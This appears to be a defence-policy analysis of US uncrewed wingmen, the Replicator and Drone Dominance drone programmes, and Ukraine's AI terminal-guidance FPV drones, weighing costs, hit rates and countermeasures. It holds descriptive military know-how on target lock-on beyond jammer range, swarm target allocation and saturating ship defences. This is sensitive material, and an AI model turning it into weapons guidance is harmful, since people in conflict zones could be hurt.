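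The US Air Force's goal for its fleet of uncrewed wingmen, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, began at 1,000 or more, then shrank to between 100 and 150 for the first phase. In June 2026 the goal was over 150 by the end of the decade. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that in September Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced a goal of at least 500 by 2032. At $30 million each, the $996.5 million in the fiscal 2027 request would buy at most 33 aircraft. Going from 150 in 2030 to 500 in 2032 would take about 175 a year, so the target depends on budgets that nobody has yet requested.

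### What the software does today

On 15 July 2026 a prototype of Anduril's jet fired a live AIM-120, a radar-guided missile, at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert. Anduril's Lattice software received the target data, and a person then authorised the shot. The Air Force says that a person will always make that decision.

| Test | Opponent | Source of the target data | What the software did |
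|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, August 2020 | Pilot in a headset | Exact data from the simulator | Flew, and fired a simulated gun |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Data supplied by the opponent | Flew attack and defence manoeuvres |
| X-62A, April 2026 | T-38 training jet | Infrared sensor on the X-62A | Flew into a position to attack |
| Anduril prototype, July 2026 | Digital target | Data passed to the software | Handled a missile shot that a person authorised |

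The July test was the closest to a real weapon but the least demanding for the AI. Carrying a missile to the right place and launching it on command is useful, but it needs none of the gunnery that beat Banger. Much of it could run on hand-written rules, as ordinary autopilots do. AIR is only now starting to test more demanding work in flight, such as deciding how several aircraft should approach an enemy who is hiding and jamming.

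China is also developing uncrewed wingmen, but displaying them in its 2025 parade did not show whether their software can manage a missile shot or keep formation with a crewed jet. Its reported swarm tests involved much smaller drones and no air combat. On the public evidence, the United States is ahead in flight-testing learned agents in fighters, but comparing the two countries' wingmen would be mostly guesswork.

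### Was the gain cumulative, and how much of it is AI?

The AI research was cheap compared with developing the CCA. AIR's $132 million and ACE's tens of millions come to less than $250 million, not counting the Air Force's own spending on test aircraft, against $1.91 billion for the CCA. The AI projects also built on one another. The contest led to the X-62A flights, ACE started the work on the VENOM kit, and AIR now uses the kit to work on problems that the contest left out.

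The connection to the CCA is looser. Heron's vice president of research told Janes that after the contest the company had only a minor subcontract on Skyborg, an earlier Air Force project for cheap autonomous aircraft. Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, also took part in ACE, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. It is now one of the developers of CCA software. People and experience have therefore carried over, but the agents mostly have not, because DARPA's planned handover is still to come. If AIR succeeds, the Air Force could load better software into jets it already owns, and the research would have improved military capability in the usual cumulative way.

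Most of the measurable advantage of uncrewed wingmen comes from the airframe. At $90 million for an F-35 and $30 million for a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), the price of two crewed fighters buys one fighter and three wingmen, so an enemy faces four aircraft instead of two. Commanders can also risk a wingman where they would not risk a pilot. An F-16 flown by an AI agent also avoids risking a pilot, but it costs as much as any other F-16.

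Autonomy makes it practical to use cheap airframes in numbers. A pilot cannot fly three other jets by hand, and a remote crew for each would need a steady radio link, which an enemy would try to jam. The less reliable the link, the more the wingman has to decide for itself, and the more valuable its learned skills become. No CCA has yet faced an opponent in combat, but the radio link is an obvious first target. AIR's later flights will include electronic warfare, which should give the first useful evidence of how the agents perform under it.

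None of this is yet a breakthrough by the tests of Krepinevich or Hundley. The 5–0 result showed a new ability in software, but it did not make pilots' skills obsolete, and the wingmen have not changed how a squadron fights. The Air Force has begun to practise deploying and supporting the wingmen at Creech and Edwards air bases. That work on adoption could matter as much as DARPA's training of the agents.

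## Replicator and the Pentagon's plan for drones in large numbers

Uncrewed wingmen cost about $30 million each, so the Air Force will get hundreds of them, not thousands. Other Pentagon officials wanted machines cheap enough to buy in bulk. On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, which aimed to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems in the air, on land and at sea within 18 to 24 months. Its main purpose was to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon called the systems "attritable", which the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) explains as cheap enough that the military can accept a greater risk of losing them.

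### Hundreds instead of thousands

The Pentagon planned to spend about $500 million on Replicator in each of fiscal years 2024 and 2025. If that $1 billion had bought 3,000 systems, each would have cost about $330,000, including its share of the software and engineering.

When the deadline passed in August 2025, the forces had received only hundreds of drones, according to current and former officials who spoke to DefenseScoop (2025). Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract. The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Two months before the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had testified that the initiative had made "enormous strides" towards its goal, according to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft.

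People familiar with the programme gave The Wall Street Journal several reasons for the shortfall. Some of the vehicles were unreliable, and manufacturers built others too slowly. The Pentagon also lacked software that could command drones from different makers together, and units struggled to work out how to use some of what they received. Only the software is mainly a research problem, while the others concern factories, testing and training, which research budgets mostly do not cover.

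Replicator's defenders told The Washington Times that its more important purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys new technology. It may have done so, but nobody set a measure for that goal, whereas Hicks had set a number and a date for the drones.

The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in 2025 and turned it into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). WJBC, an American radio station, reported, citing the Journal, that the new office worked under Special Operations Command and had less than two years to deliver. Its director, Major General Steven M. Marks, told senators in March 2026 that operators and engineers work side by side, try equipment until it fails, and fix it on the spot (*Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*, 2026). He said this "works", but his written statement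 gave no delivery figures.

### What it takes to command many drones at once

If each drone has its own pilot, a thousand drones need a thousand pilots and a thousand video links. The alternative is swarming, which some observers thought Replicator could lead to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2024). Swarming depends on four abilities, and a failure in one tends to impair the others.

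The drones need to exchange data while an enemy jams their radio links with noise on the same frequencies. Their radios can hop between frequencies, or pass messages through neighbouring drones to get around the jammed area, but traffic grows quickly with the number of drones. If every drone sent a separate message to every other, 10 drones would need 90 messages for each update and 200 would need 39,800. Engineers therefore limit most exchanges to neighbours and to short reports of position, fuel and current task.

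The drones also need to locate objects consistently. Without satellite navigation, each drone estimates its position from its own motion, and the drones' errors diverge over time. Suppose drone A's estimate is 60 metres east of its true position, and drone B's is 40 metres west of its true position. If A reports a parked launcher and B flies to the reported coordinates, B arrives 100 metres from the launcher. The drones can reduce the error by measuring the distances between them, or by matching camera images to a stored map.

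Sending each drone to its nearest target can make the group fly farther than necessary. Suppose drone A is 2 km from the first target and 3 km from the second, while drone B is 3 km from the first and 10 km from the second. If A takes its nearest target, B has to fly 10 km, and the total is 12 km. If they swap, the total is 6 km. One common way to divide the targets is an auction, in which each drone bids the extra distance it would fly if it lost its preferred target. Both prefer the first target, and B gets it because it bids 7 km and A bids 1 km. But if jamming cuts the link between them, each may treat its own bid as the winning one, and neither attacks the second target.

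Finally, a person has to supervise the group. If each drone needs 20 seconds of attention every five minutes, one operator can handle 15 at most. If jamming or an unexpected target raises that to a minute, the limit falls to five. One soldier may therefore be able to control far fewer drones in battle than in a demonstration on a quiet range.

Mixed groups are also harder to coordinate because makers use different message formats. Linking ten makers' products in pairs takes 45 translators, while a common standard takes ten adapters. In November 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, hired three companies to write software for coordinating mixed groups. The Journal's sources singled out this coordination as the weak part of Replicator.

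Very few test results for American coordination software are public. In 2026 the Pentagon gave Shield AI a contract to put its Hivemind software on long-range attack drones so that one operator could manage a swarm, according to SamSearch's *DoD Grants Shield AI Contract for LUCAS Drone Autonomous Software Integration*, a page on a contracts website. The page reports no test results, and public results are also missing for the Chinese demonstration with 200 drones.

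### The Drone Dominance contests

In December 2025 the Pentagon started a second effort, Drone Dominance, that mostly avoided the coordination problem. It buys small first-person-view attack drones, which an operator flies into a target while watching through the drone's camera. The Pentagon planned to spend $1 billion over two years in four contests called Gauntlets, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025). Twelve companies would build 30,000 drones at $5,000 each in the first contest, and five would build 150,000 at $2,300 each in the last.

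The first contest ended in March 2026. Skycutter, a London company with a Ukrainian-designed drone, scored 99.3 out of 100, and the Californian firm Neros came second with 87.5. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) attributes the gap to Skycutter's glass fibre, up to 20 km long, which unwinds behind the drone and carries the control signal and video as light. This leaves no radio link to jam, although the cable can snag or break. Military operators flew the drones after two hours' training on each system. Skycutter used a cable instead of AI to overcome jamming, and each of its drones still had a human pilot.

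The second contest, at Fort Carson in Colorado in August, was harder. Drones had to find and hit targets up to 15 km away, partly at night, and face electronic warfare in separate trials, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. Neros led the close-quarters category and Perennial Autonomy led the long-range one. The Neros drone can fly itself to a target its operator has selected, which helps when the link to the operator fails. The Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial (Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026)).

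Drone prices may not be falling as planned. Neros has received roughly $100 million in orders from the contests. Its known orders come to 18,400 drones, or about $5,400 each, although later models may include more expensive equipment.

| Programme | Goal | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Multiple thousands by August 2025 | Hundreds, August 2025 |
| Drone Dominance, first contest | 30,000 drones, delivered within 4.5 months | 22,320 ordered and 13,440 delivered, 25 August 2026 |
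| Drone Dominance, second contest | 60,000 drones | Winners announced in September 2026 |
| Army "launched effects", small drones that aircraft or vehicles release | Across the force by the end of 2026 | Nearly 1,500, late November 2026 |
| Deliveries to Central Command | None published | Over 1,300 attack drones, 100 vessels and 24,000 counter-drone systems, 4 November 2026 |

Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) reports, using the programme's own tracker, that only three of the 11 companies from the first contest had finished their orders. The likely cause was a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and sensors, because American law bars the military from using the cheap Chinese parts that Russia and Ukraine rely on. The Pentagon expected the shortage and hoped large orders would persuade suppliers to expand.

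The Department of War quoted an official who said that it had ordered 30,000 drones, nearly 8,000 more than the tracker showed in August. Tech Times attributes the gap, which was 10,000 at the time, to a missing contract for the company in third place. One contract cannot explain the whole gap, because Inside Unmanned Systems puts the individual contracts at 1,500 to 3,000 drones each. All the drones that three of the companies, including Skycutter, had shipped were still awaiting inspection, so they had not yet been fielded.

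MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* reports the Central Command figures. More than 90% of those systems are defences against drones. The Army's count, from Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, covers 11 divisions and three task forces, an average of just over 100 drones each.

### A new command without a budget

At the end of June 2026 Hegseth put the DAWG and the counter-drone task force under a single manager for unmanned systems, Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit. Under the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), West can impose common technical standards, which addresses one of Replicator's failures. He can also direct the armed services' drone budgets and decide when a system is ready for mass production.

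Three months later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with a target date of 1 October 2027 (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*). Its "service-like authorities" would let it buy equipment and develop its own specialists as well as direct operations. West and a senior Navy SEAL, Max Strasiser, lead the preparations, called Project Agincourt.

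The president can create the command without a new law, but the Senate has to confirm its commander, and the buying powers may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would authorise a similar command with more limited buying powers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that the committee wants to permit the command but not require it.

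The start-up money for the Pentagon's new autonomous command, AUTOWARCOM, was to come from the reconciliation bill (Myers 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*), which the White House had nearly abandoned by early December. The Pentagon still published a timetable on 3 December that includes choosing a commander for the president to nominate by early January. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about whether Congress will back the command in the annual defence bill.

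The Army has planned adoption in more detail. Its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered planners to fit autonomous systems into at least six kinds of unit, from armour to engineers, and to add drone and robotics specialists where applicable (Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026)). He also ordered a separate Army command for autonomous systems, but did not say who would lead it or when it would open.

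### The argument over pace

Hegseth and his allies argue that quantity alone changes warfare. In the Agincourt memo, Hegseth wrote that cheap, precise weapons built at massive scale threaten the expensive ships, aircraft and vehicles that American forces depend on. The arithmetic of overwhelming a ship's defenses supports him. Suppose a ship carries 100 interceptors, each of which destroys a drone nine times out of ten. If 100 drones attack, about 10 get through. If 200 attack, the ship runs out of interceptors and about 110 get through, eleven times as many.

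The example only works for drones that can reach the ship. The long-range test in the second Gauntlet was a strike from 15 km, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. Small quadcopters would help infantry who were already ashore, but they are poorly suited to the distances involved in a conflict with China, the country that prompted Replicator.

Hegseth describes the $50 billion he is seeking as a one-time investment that would take the forces from thousands of systems to hundreds of thousands and eventually millions (ExecutiveGov). Large orders could pay for the component factories that the United States lacks. But a single large purchase is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own argument that drones change within weeks. Much of the stock would age in storage, and the new factories would need other customers once the order was filled.

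Critics in Congress object to how the programme is funded and how fast it is moving. Senator Tim Kaine worried that paying for defence through repeated reconciliation bills sets a dangerous precedent, Defense One (2026) reported. In May, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, asked whether the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, were keeping up with the DAWG. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, replied that the policy "absolutely needs updating" (The Cipher Brief). His reasons included new threats and lessons from Iran, so he and Ernst agreed that the rules had fallen behind, but not necessarily on how strict the new ones should be.

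Testing is the more immediate concern. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to cut its staff and drop work that the law does not require, according to GAO (2026). Programmes on one of the faster buying routes also fall outside the office's formal mandate (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). Congress set up the office in 1983 after failures such as the M-16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. Now West, whose job is to deliver drones quickly, also oversees their operational testing. He can halt the fielding of a bad system, but doing so would delay the deliveries he is responsible for.

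West and Strasiser promised in October that "evidence will decide outcomes" and that weak systems would lose their funding, though their letter gave no start date for operational tests (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). The contests are a good start because they rank products by performance, but the record so far supports the critics. Parts shortages slowed the first Gauntlet's deliveries, and unreliable vehicles and missing software held back Replicator. More money could ease the parts shortages within a few years, but it would do much less for the other problems without time for testing and training.

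### What the quantity has bought

The effort has lasted just over three years. Besides the $1 billion planned for Replicator and a similar sum for Drone Dominance, the Pentagon says it invested more than $6 billion in unmanned systems of all kinds in the year to November 2026. The measured gain is mostly in the number of machines, which falls short of the goals. The Gauntlet scores compare drones with one another, not with the mortars and guided missiles that a squad might use instead.

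Central Command announced its first squadron of cheap one-way attack drones, equipped with SpektreWorks' LUCAS, in December 2025 (CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025)). It used them in the opening strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Confirms First Combat Use Of Low-Cost, One-Way Attack Drones*. Most weapons take longer to reach combat. Without a published hit rate, it is impossible to say whether the drones did more than add to a bombardment that aircraft and missiles would have carried out anyway.

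Opponents already know the obvious countermeasures, since jamming shaped the first contest and American forces have bought thousands of systems to stop enemy drones. Fibre-optic cable and terminal guidance counter jamming, but neither protects a drone from a cheap interceptor.

The Pentagon has built on earlier work in how it buys drones, as Replicator's defenders hoped. The second contest added night flights and more complex urban and confined settings, and Neros earned a bonus order by delivering its first order in full. Military capability has built up less. The drones have not yet changed how American units fight, so they are not a breakthrough by the tests of Krepinevich and Hundley. The software for commanding mixed groups would come closest to a new ability, but the money requested for it depended on the stalled reconciliation bill.

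## Self-guiding drones in Ukraine

Skycutter won the Pentagon's first drone contest with a Ukrainian design that trails a cable to defeat jamming. Ukrainian engineers have also countered jamming with terminal guidance, in which a small camera and computer on the drone steer it to the target after the pilot loses contact. Ukraine funded this through modest grants and quick purchases rather than a large research programme, and its forces were using it widely by 2025. Makers and officials say hits rose several-fold, but the gain appears smaller in the few more independent figures.

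### The last few hundred metres

A first-person-view (FPV) drone sends live video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio, often over several kilometres. The link is weakest just before impact, when hills and buildings block the signal and portable jammers around valuable vehicles and positions drown it out with noise. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews, estimates that portable Russian jammers reach roughly 200 to 300 metres. Larger ones cover much wider areas.

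At 90 km/h a drone crosses the last 250 metres in ten seconds. Software that can hold on to one object for ten seconds therefore solves much of the problem, and a cheap chip can manage that. Two Ukrainian systems that CSIS describes, VGI-9 and a module from a company called The Fourth Law, work in much the same way:

1. The pilot flies to the target area by radio. VGI-9 also needs a PIN code before each mission, so an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its guidance.
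2. If jamming breaks the link on the way, VGI-9 has a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.
3. The pilot finds a target, checks it on an enlarged picture and locks on. The software marks the object and takes over the steering.
4. In The Fourth Law's module, one algorithm follows the object and another controls the flight, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's edges as it moves.
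5. If the radio still works, a VGI-9 pilot can nudge the drone towards thinner armour. If it has failed, the drone finishes the attack alone.

A person still picks the target, though newer modules suggest possible ones. One module, AURA AI, draws rectangles around possible targets and attacks only after the operator confirms, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*.

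The method depends on the drone locking on to its target from beyond the jammer's range. The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module covers the final 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which summarises reporting by Le Monde. That is enough against a jammer with a 300-metre range but not against a much stronger one. CSIS reports that target recognition now works at about 1 km in combat, up from 300 metres, so the outcome changes as either side extends its range.

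Drones can also fail after locking on to a target. They usually hit a vehicle somewhere other than its weakest point, so a tank may survive. An engineer in a brigade that bought TFL-1 told Le Monde that recognising soldiers on foot is very hard without better optics. Makers told CSIS that VGI-9 could hit vehicles moving at 80 km/h, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. Decoys and camouflage force developers to keep retraining their models. Once a drone loses its link to the operator, nobody can call off a mistaken lock, and an expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error on a long autonomous flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

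### How often the drones hit

The best-known figure is the CSIS estimate that guidance raises drones' success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. It comes from interviews with Ukrainian officers and company staff, who agreed on the numbers, rather than published records. Some of those companies sell guidance systems. CSIS summarises the gain as three to four times, but its ranges allow for 3.5 to 8 times.

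Much of the uncertainty is about how often pilots hit their targets without guidance. CSIS also reports a rate of 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, uses that higher baseline and a guided rate of about 80 per cent, which reduces the gain to between 1.6 and 2.7 times. If both baselines are right, guidance helps beginners most.

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) provides the most useful independent baseline. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months on a Ukrainian FPV team and counted its missions. The team hit its target with a working warhead in 43 per cent of sorties. The rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent if it includes missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 per cent of sorties.

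Based on those numbers, if guidance had prevented every loss to enemy jamming and the saved drones had done as well as the others, this team's hit rate would have been roughly 62 per cent (43 out of 69). Guidance might also correct some of the pilots' misses, but it would not fix the roughly 10 per cent of sorties in which the drone reached its target and the warhead failed to explode.

| Source | Without guidance | With guidance | Evidence |
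|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20%, or 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | 70–80% | Interviews |
| Jajcay | 43% | 62%, if guidance had cancelled all enemy jamming | One team's records, and the estimate above |
| Velhan | – | 10 out of 10 | One unit's test launches |
| Velhan | – | About half of 20 | Another brigade's first combat strikes |

The last two rows describe the same module. It hit its target in all ten tests but in about half of its twenty combat strikes, which is a good reason to distrust test results. Twenty strikes is also a small sample, compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent.

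Ukraine's most careful public test so far is a 2026 trial described in the Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Seven makers' drones each had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven succeeded at least twice in three attempts. The result answers the doubt about moving trucks, but it does not establish a hit rate of 70 or 80 per cent. If every maker's drone hit only 60 per cent of the time, six or more would still succeed at least twice in nearly a quarter of such trials. The ministry's description also does not mention jamming.

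Guidance probably raised the hit rate of a competent team like Jajcay's by between a sixth and three-quarters. The several-fold gain may be real for new pilots. CSIS reports that soldiers learn the guided mode in less than a day. The standard course for drone pilots takes about five weeks, and Jajcay thinks it does not produce reliable pilots.

### Cheap modules and small grants

The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100. The company claims that the module makes strikes two to four times as effective for 10 per cent more money, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning*. At that price, the module would add 10 per cent or less only to the cost of drones that sell for at least $500. A complete drone with the module costs 18,500 hryvnias, which Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025)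 converts to $382, though the exchange rate elsewhere in the article makes it about $448.

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it contracted for that year. An analyst quoted by Breaking Defense (2025) estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. The article's forecast of "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" is too high. If half of the drones hit three or four times as often and the other half do not change, the fleet scores 2 to 2.5 times as many hits.

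It is unclear whether Ukraine reached half. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still described the AI in both sides' drones as limited. The Ministry of Defence says that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold in 2026 and that its forces use more than 70 AI systems for strikes, but it gives no starting number. Buying ten times as many drones could also produce a tenfold rise in hits, with no change in the hit rate.

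Some of the money goes through Brave1, a government body that gives grants, runs trials and operates an online shop for military units. In September 2025 it opened a competition offering makers of AI weapons up to 100 million hryvnias, about $2.4 million (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Up to UAH 100 million for breakthrough AI solutions*, 2025). The priorities included autonomous drones, guidance for interceptors and training simulators. Ten maximum awards would total about $24 million, less than a fifth of what DARPA has put into its AIR programme for fighter aircraft.

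Brave1 also lets front-line units choose what to buy. They earn points for confirmed hits and spend them in the shop, where each point buys about 10,000 hryvnias of equipment. Hits with a TFL-1 drone earn extra points. The system quickly shows makers which products work. The extra points also give crews a reason to use guided drones for their easiest shots, which would make the drones look more effective than they are.

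Supplying modules on a large scale is affordable. Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Fitting half of them with modules at $50 to $100 each would cost between $112 million and $225 million a year. OSW, a Warsaw think tank, reports that Ukraine's drone makers earned up to 100 billion hryvnias (around $2.4 billion) in 2024.

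### What a destroyed target costs

The table shows the cost of destroying one target, calculated as the price of a sortie divided by the hit rate. The price is based on the $500 that Jajcay gives for the materials of one sortie, plus $100 for a module. The calculation assumes that one hit is enough, every module works and the pilots' time costs nothing.

| Hit rates assumed | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
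| 15% rising to 75%, the middle of the CSIS ranges | $3,330 | $800 |
| 43% rising to 62%, Jajcay's team with enemy jamming cancelled | $1,160 | $970 |
| 43% rising to 50%, Jajcay's team against the brigade's first 20 strikes | $1,160 | $1,200 |

Guidance cuts the cost by about three-quarters in the first case and a sixth in the second, but raises it slightly in the third. CSIS says that one or two guided drones can do the work of eight or nine unguided ones, but this does not independently confirm the top row, because needing eight or nine drones is the same as having a hit rate of 11 to 13 per cent. To save money, a module has to raise the hit rate by a larger percentage than it raises the price. If it adds 20 per cent to the price, the hit rate for Jajcay's team would have to rise from 43 to about 52 per cent.

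Less precise hits could also reverse the result. If a pilot who aims for weak points needs two hits to destroy a vehicle and the software needs three, the middle row becomes $2,320 without guidance and $2,910 with it. Jammers strong enough to prevent the drone from locking on would have a similar effect.

The comparison also changes if another weapon can do the job. Jajcay writes that most of his team's sorties were against targets that mortars or other drones had already hit, and that a mortar shell costs less than $100. At that price, a mortar that needs fewer than about ten shells costs less than every guided figure in the table except the first, which it beats only if it needs eight or fewer. Guidance is worth most against moving or sheltered targets that a mortar cannot hit. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that the choice of a strike weapon should depend on logistics and upkeep as well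 as price. The calculation also leaves out the savings from faster training.

### Measure and countermeasure

Drones and their countermeasures change quickly. An analyst quoted by Army Technology says that better defences can make even the best drone variants redundant within a few weeks.

Fibre-optic control was the main alternative to terminal guidance. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact, so the drone needs no lock or recognition software, but it may tangle its cable if it turns back on its route. Russia invested heavily in this method. Russia closed the gap with Ukraine for a while in 2025, according to the analyst Rob Lee, quoted in Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026). Russian drones of several kinds were then attacking Ukraine's supply lines. On one highway near Pokrovsk they hit two or three vehicles a day, and soldiers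 had to carry supplies on foot, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*.

That advantage lasted about a year. By May 2026 a 50 km spool of cable cost around $2,500, up from $300, while a radio-controlled drone could cost as little as $350. Even so, Ukraine's National Guard now uses fibre-optic control for 70 per cent of its drones, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*). A large force would probably not choose cable if AI guidance worked as well as its makers claim.

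Ukraine's lead in guided FPV drones was also short. These drones reached the front on a large scale in 2025, and by the end of that year Ukrainian experts believed Russia was starting mass production of the V2U, a partly autonomous drone with a reported range of 100 km. According to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Russia began using Koshchei, a fast reconnaissance drone with AI and obstacle avoidance, in October 2026. These reports show that Russia has such drones, but not how well they work. CSIS expects encrypted software to preserve some of Ukraine's lead, because an enemy can copy hardware within weeks but the code is much harder to extract.

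Guided drones with longer range have given Ukraine a more lasting advantage. The Hornet, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, costs around $5,000, flies up to 200 km and can attack partly on its own. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in three months, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). Together they cost about $50 million, less than two of the US Air Force's uncrewed wingmen. A Ukrainian drone operator told the Kyiv Independent that Russian units had moved their stores, previously 60–80 km behind the front, to 100 km or more. RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute, doubts that the move will help for long, because the drones can wait over the longer roads and attack convoys. Ukraine's advantage dates from the spring of 2026 and still held in early December.

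In the air war over Ukrainian cities, Ukraine is the side looking for a countermeasure. Russia's Shahed-type attack drones cost at least $35,000 each, while a Ukrainian Sting interceptor costs about $2,300. Some interceptors already bring down Shaheds autonomously, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors*. During an attack on 13 and 14 May 2026, Ukraine reported stopping 94 per cent of 1,567 drones, with interceptors accounting for around 30 per cent of the drones shot down. The 94 per cent figure overstates the improvement, because very large attacks already did badly. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that only 5 per cent of the drones hit in some large attacks of 2025, compared with 17 per cent over that December as a whole.

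Russia has responded to Ukraine's interceptors with faster, jet-powered drones. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine was shooting down 55 per cent of them by September 2026, and that President Zelensky said Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. The interceptors' advantage over slower drones had lasted only a few months before the jet drones began to erode it.

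Russia's Rubicon units also hunt Ukrainian drone operators and jammers, according to Forces News' *Ukraine can't concentrate forces*. Better guidance in the last ten seconds of a flight doesn't protect operators from these attacks.

### Did better hits move the front?

Ukraine went from a first order of 10,000 guided drones to widespread use in about a year. Its defence technology companies together attracted about $129 million of investment in 2025, most of it in AI and software, according to KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026). Heavy fighting also gave developers film of real targets and crews who reported faults within days. A country at peace could offer similar grants, but would find it harder to get that feedback.

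The measured gain is harder to connect with the course of the war. Russia took hundreds of square kilometres a month in 2024 and 2025 but has averaged about 10.5 a month since May 2026, according to Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*. Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026) reports that Russia took just under 20 square kilometres in November, while Ukraine's General Staff counted 68,104 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded, the highest monthly figure of the war.

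The casualty figure comes from one of the two armies. Leaked Russian registry data contain nearly 500,000 military deaths up to late September 2026, or about 9,000 a month, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces have advanced in two areas of Donetsk Oblast*. These data support the claim of enormous losses but cannot confirm the November record. The Institute for the Study of War's figure of 3,424 casualties per square kilometre gained is less informative than it looks, because the net gain was close to zero. Russian troops captured or infiltrated about 232 square kilometres that month, and Ukrainian troops cleared about 214.

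The timing suggests that higher FPV hit rates did not stop the Russian advance. Guided FPV drones became common in 2025, when Russia was still gaining ground quickly. The advance stalled in 2026, when guided mid-range drones arrived. The Institute for the Study of War credits Ukraine's mid-range strikes with impeding the Russians, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine gains advantage on battlefield thanks to drones*. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) similarly calls the guided FPVs helpful and the mid-range drones possibly decisive.

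Nobody has separated the effect of AI from the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. Russian forces lost access to Starlink, the satellite network that Ukrainian drone units still use. In four months Russia met only 16 per cent of its target for recruiting students as drone operators, and the price of cable rose about eightfold.

The two sides' gains have only partly cancelled out. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, found that Russia had reduced Ukraine's advantage by copying its drone tactics. But drones can attack almost anything that moves in a belt about 30 km deep. This hurts the attacker more, and Russia has done most of the attacking. Improvements by both sides can therefore slow the front while raising losses on both.

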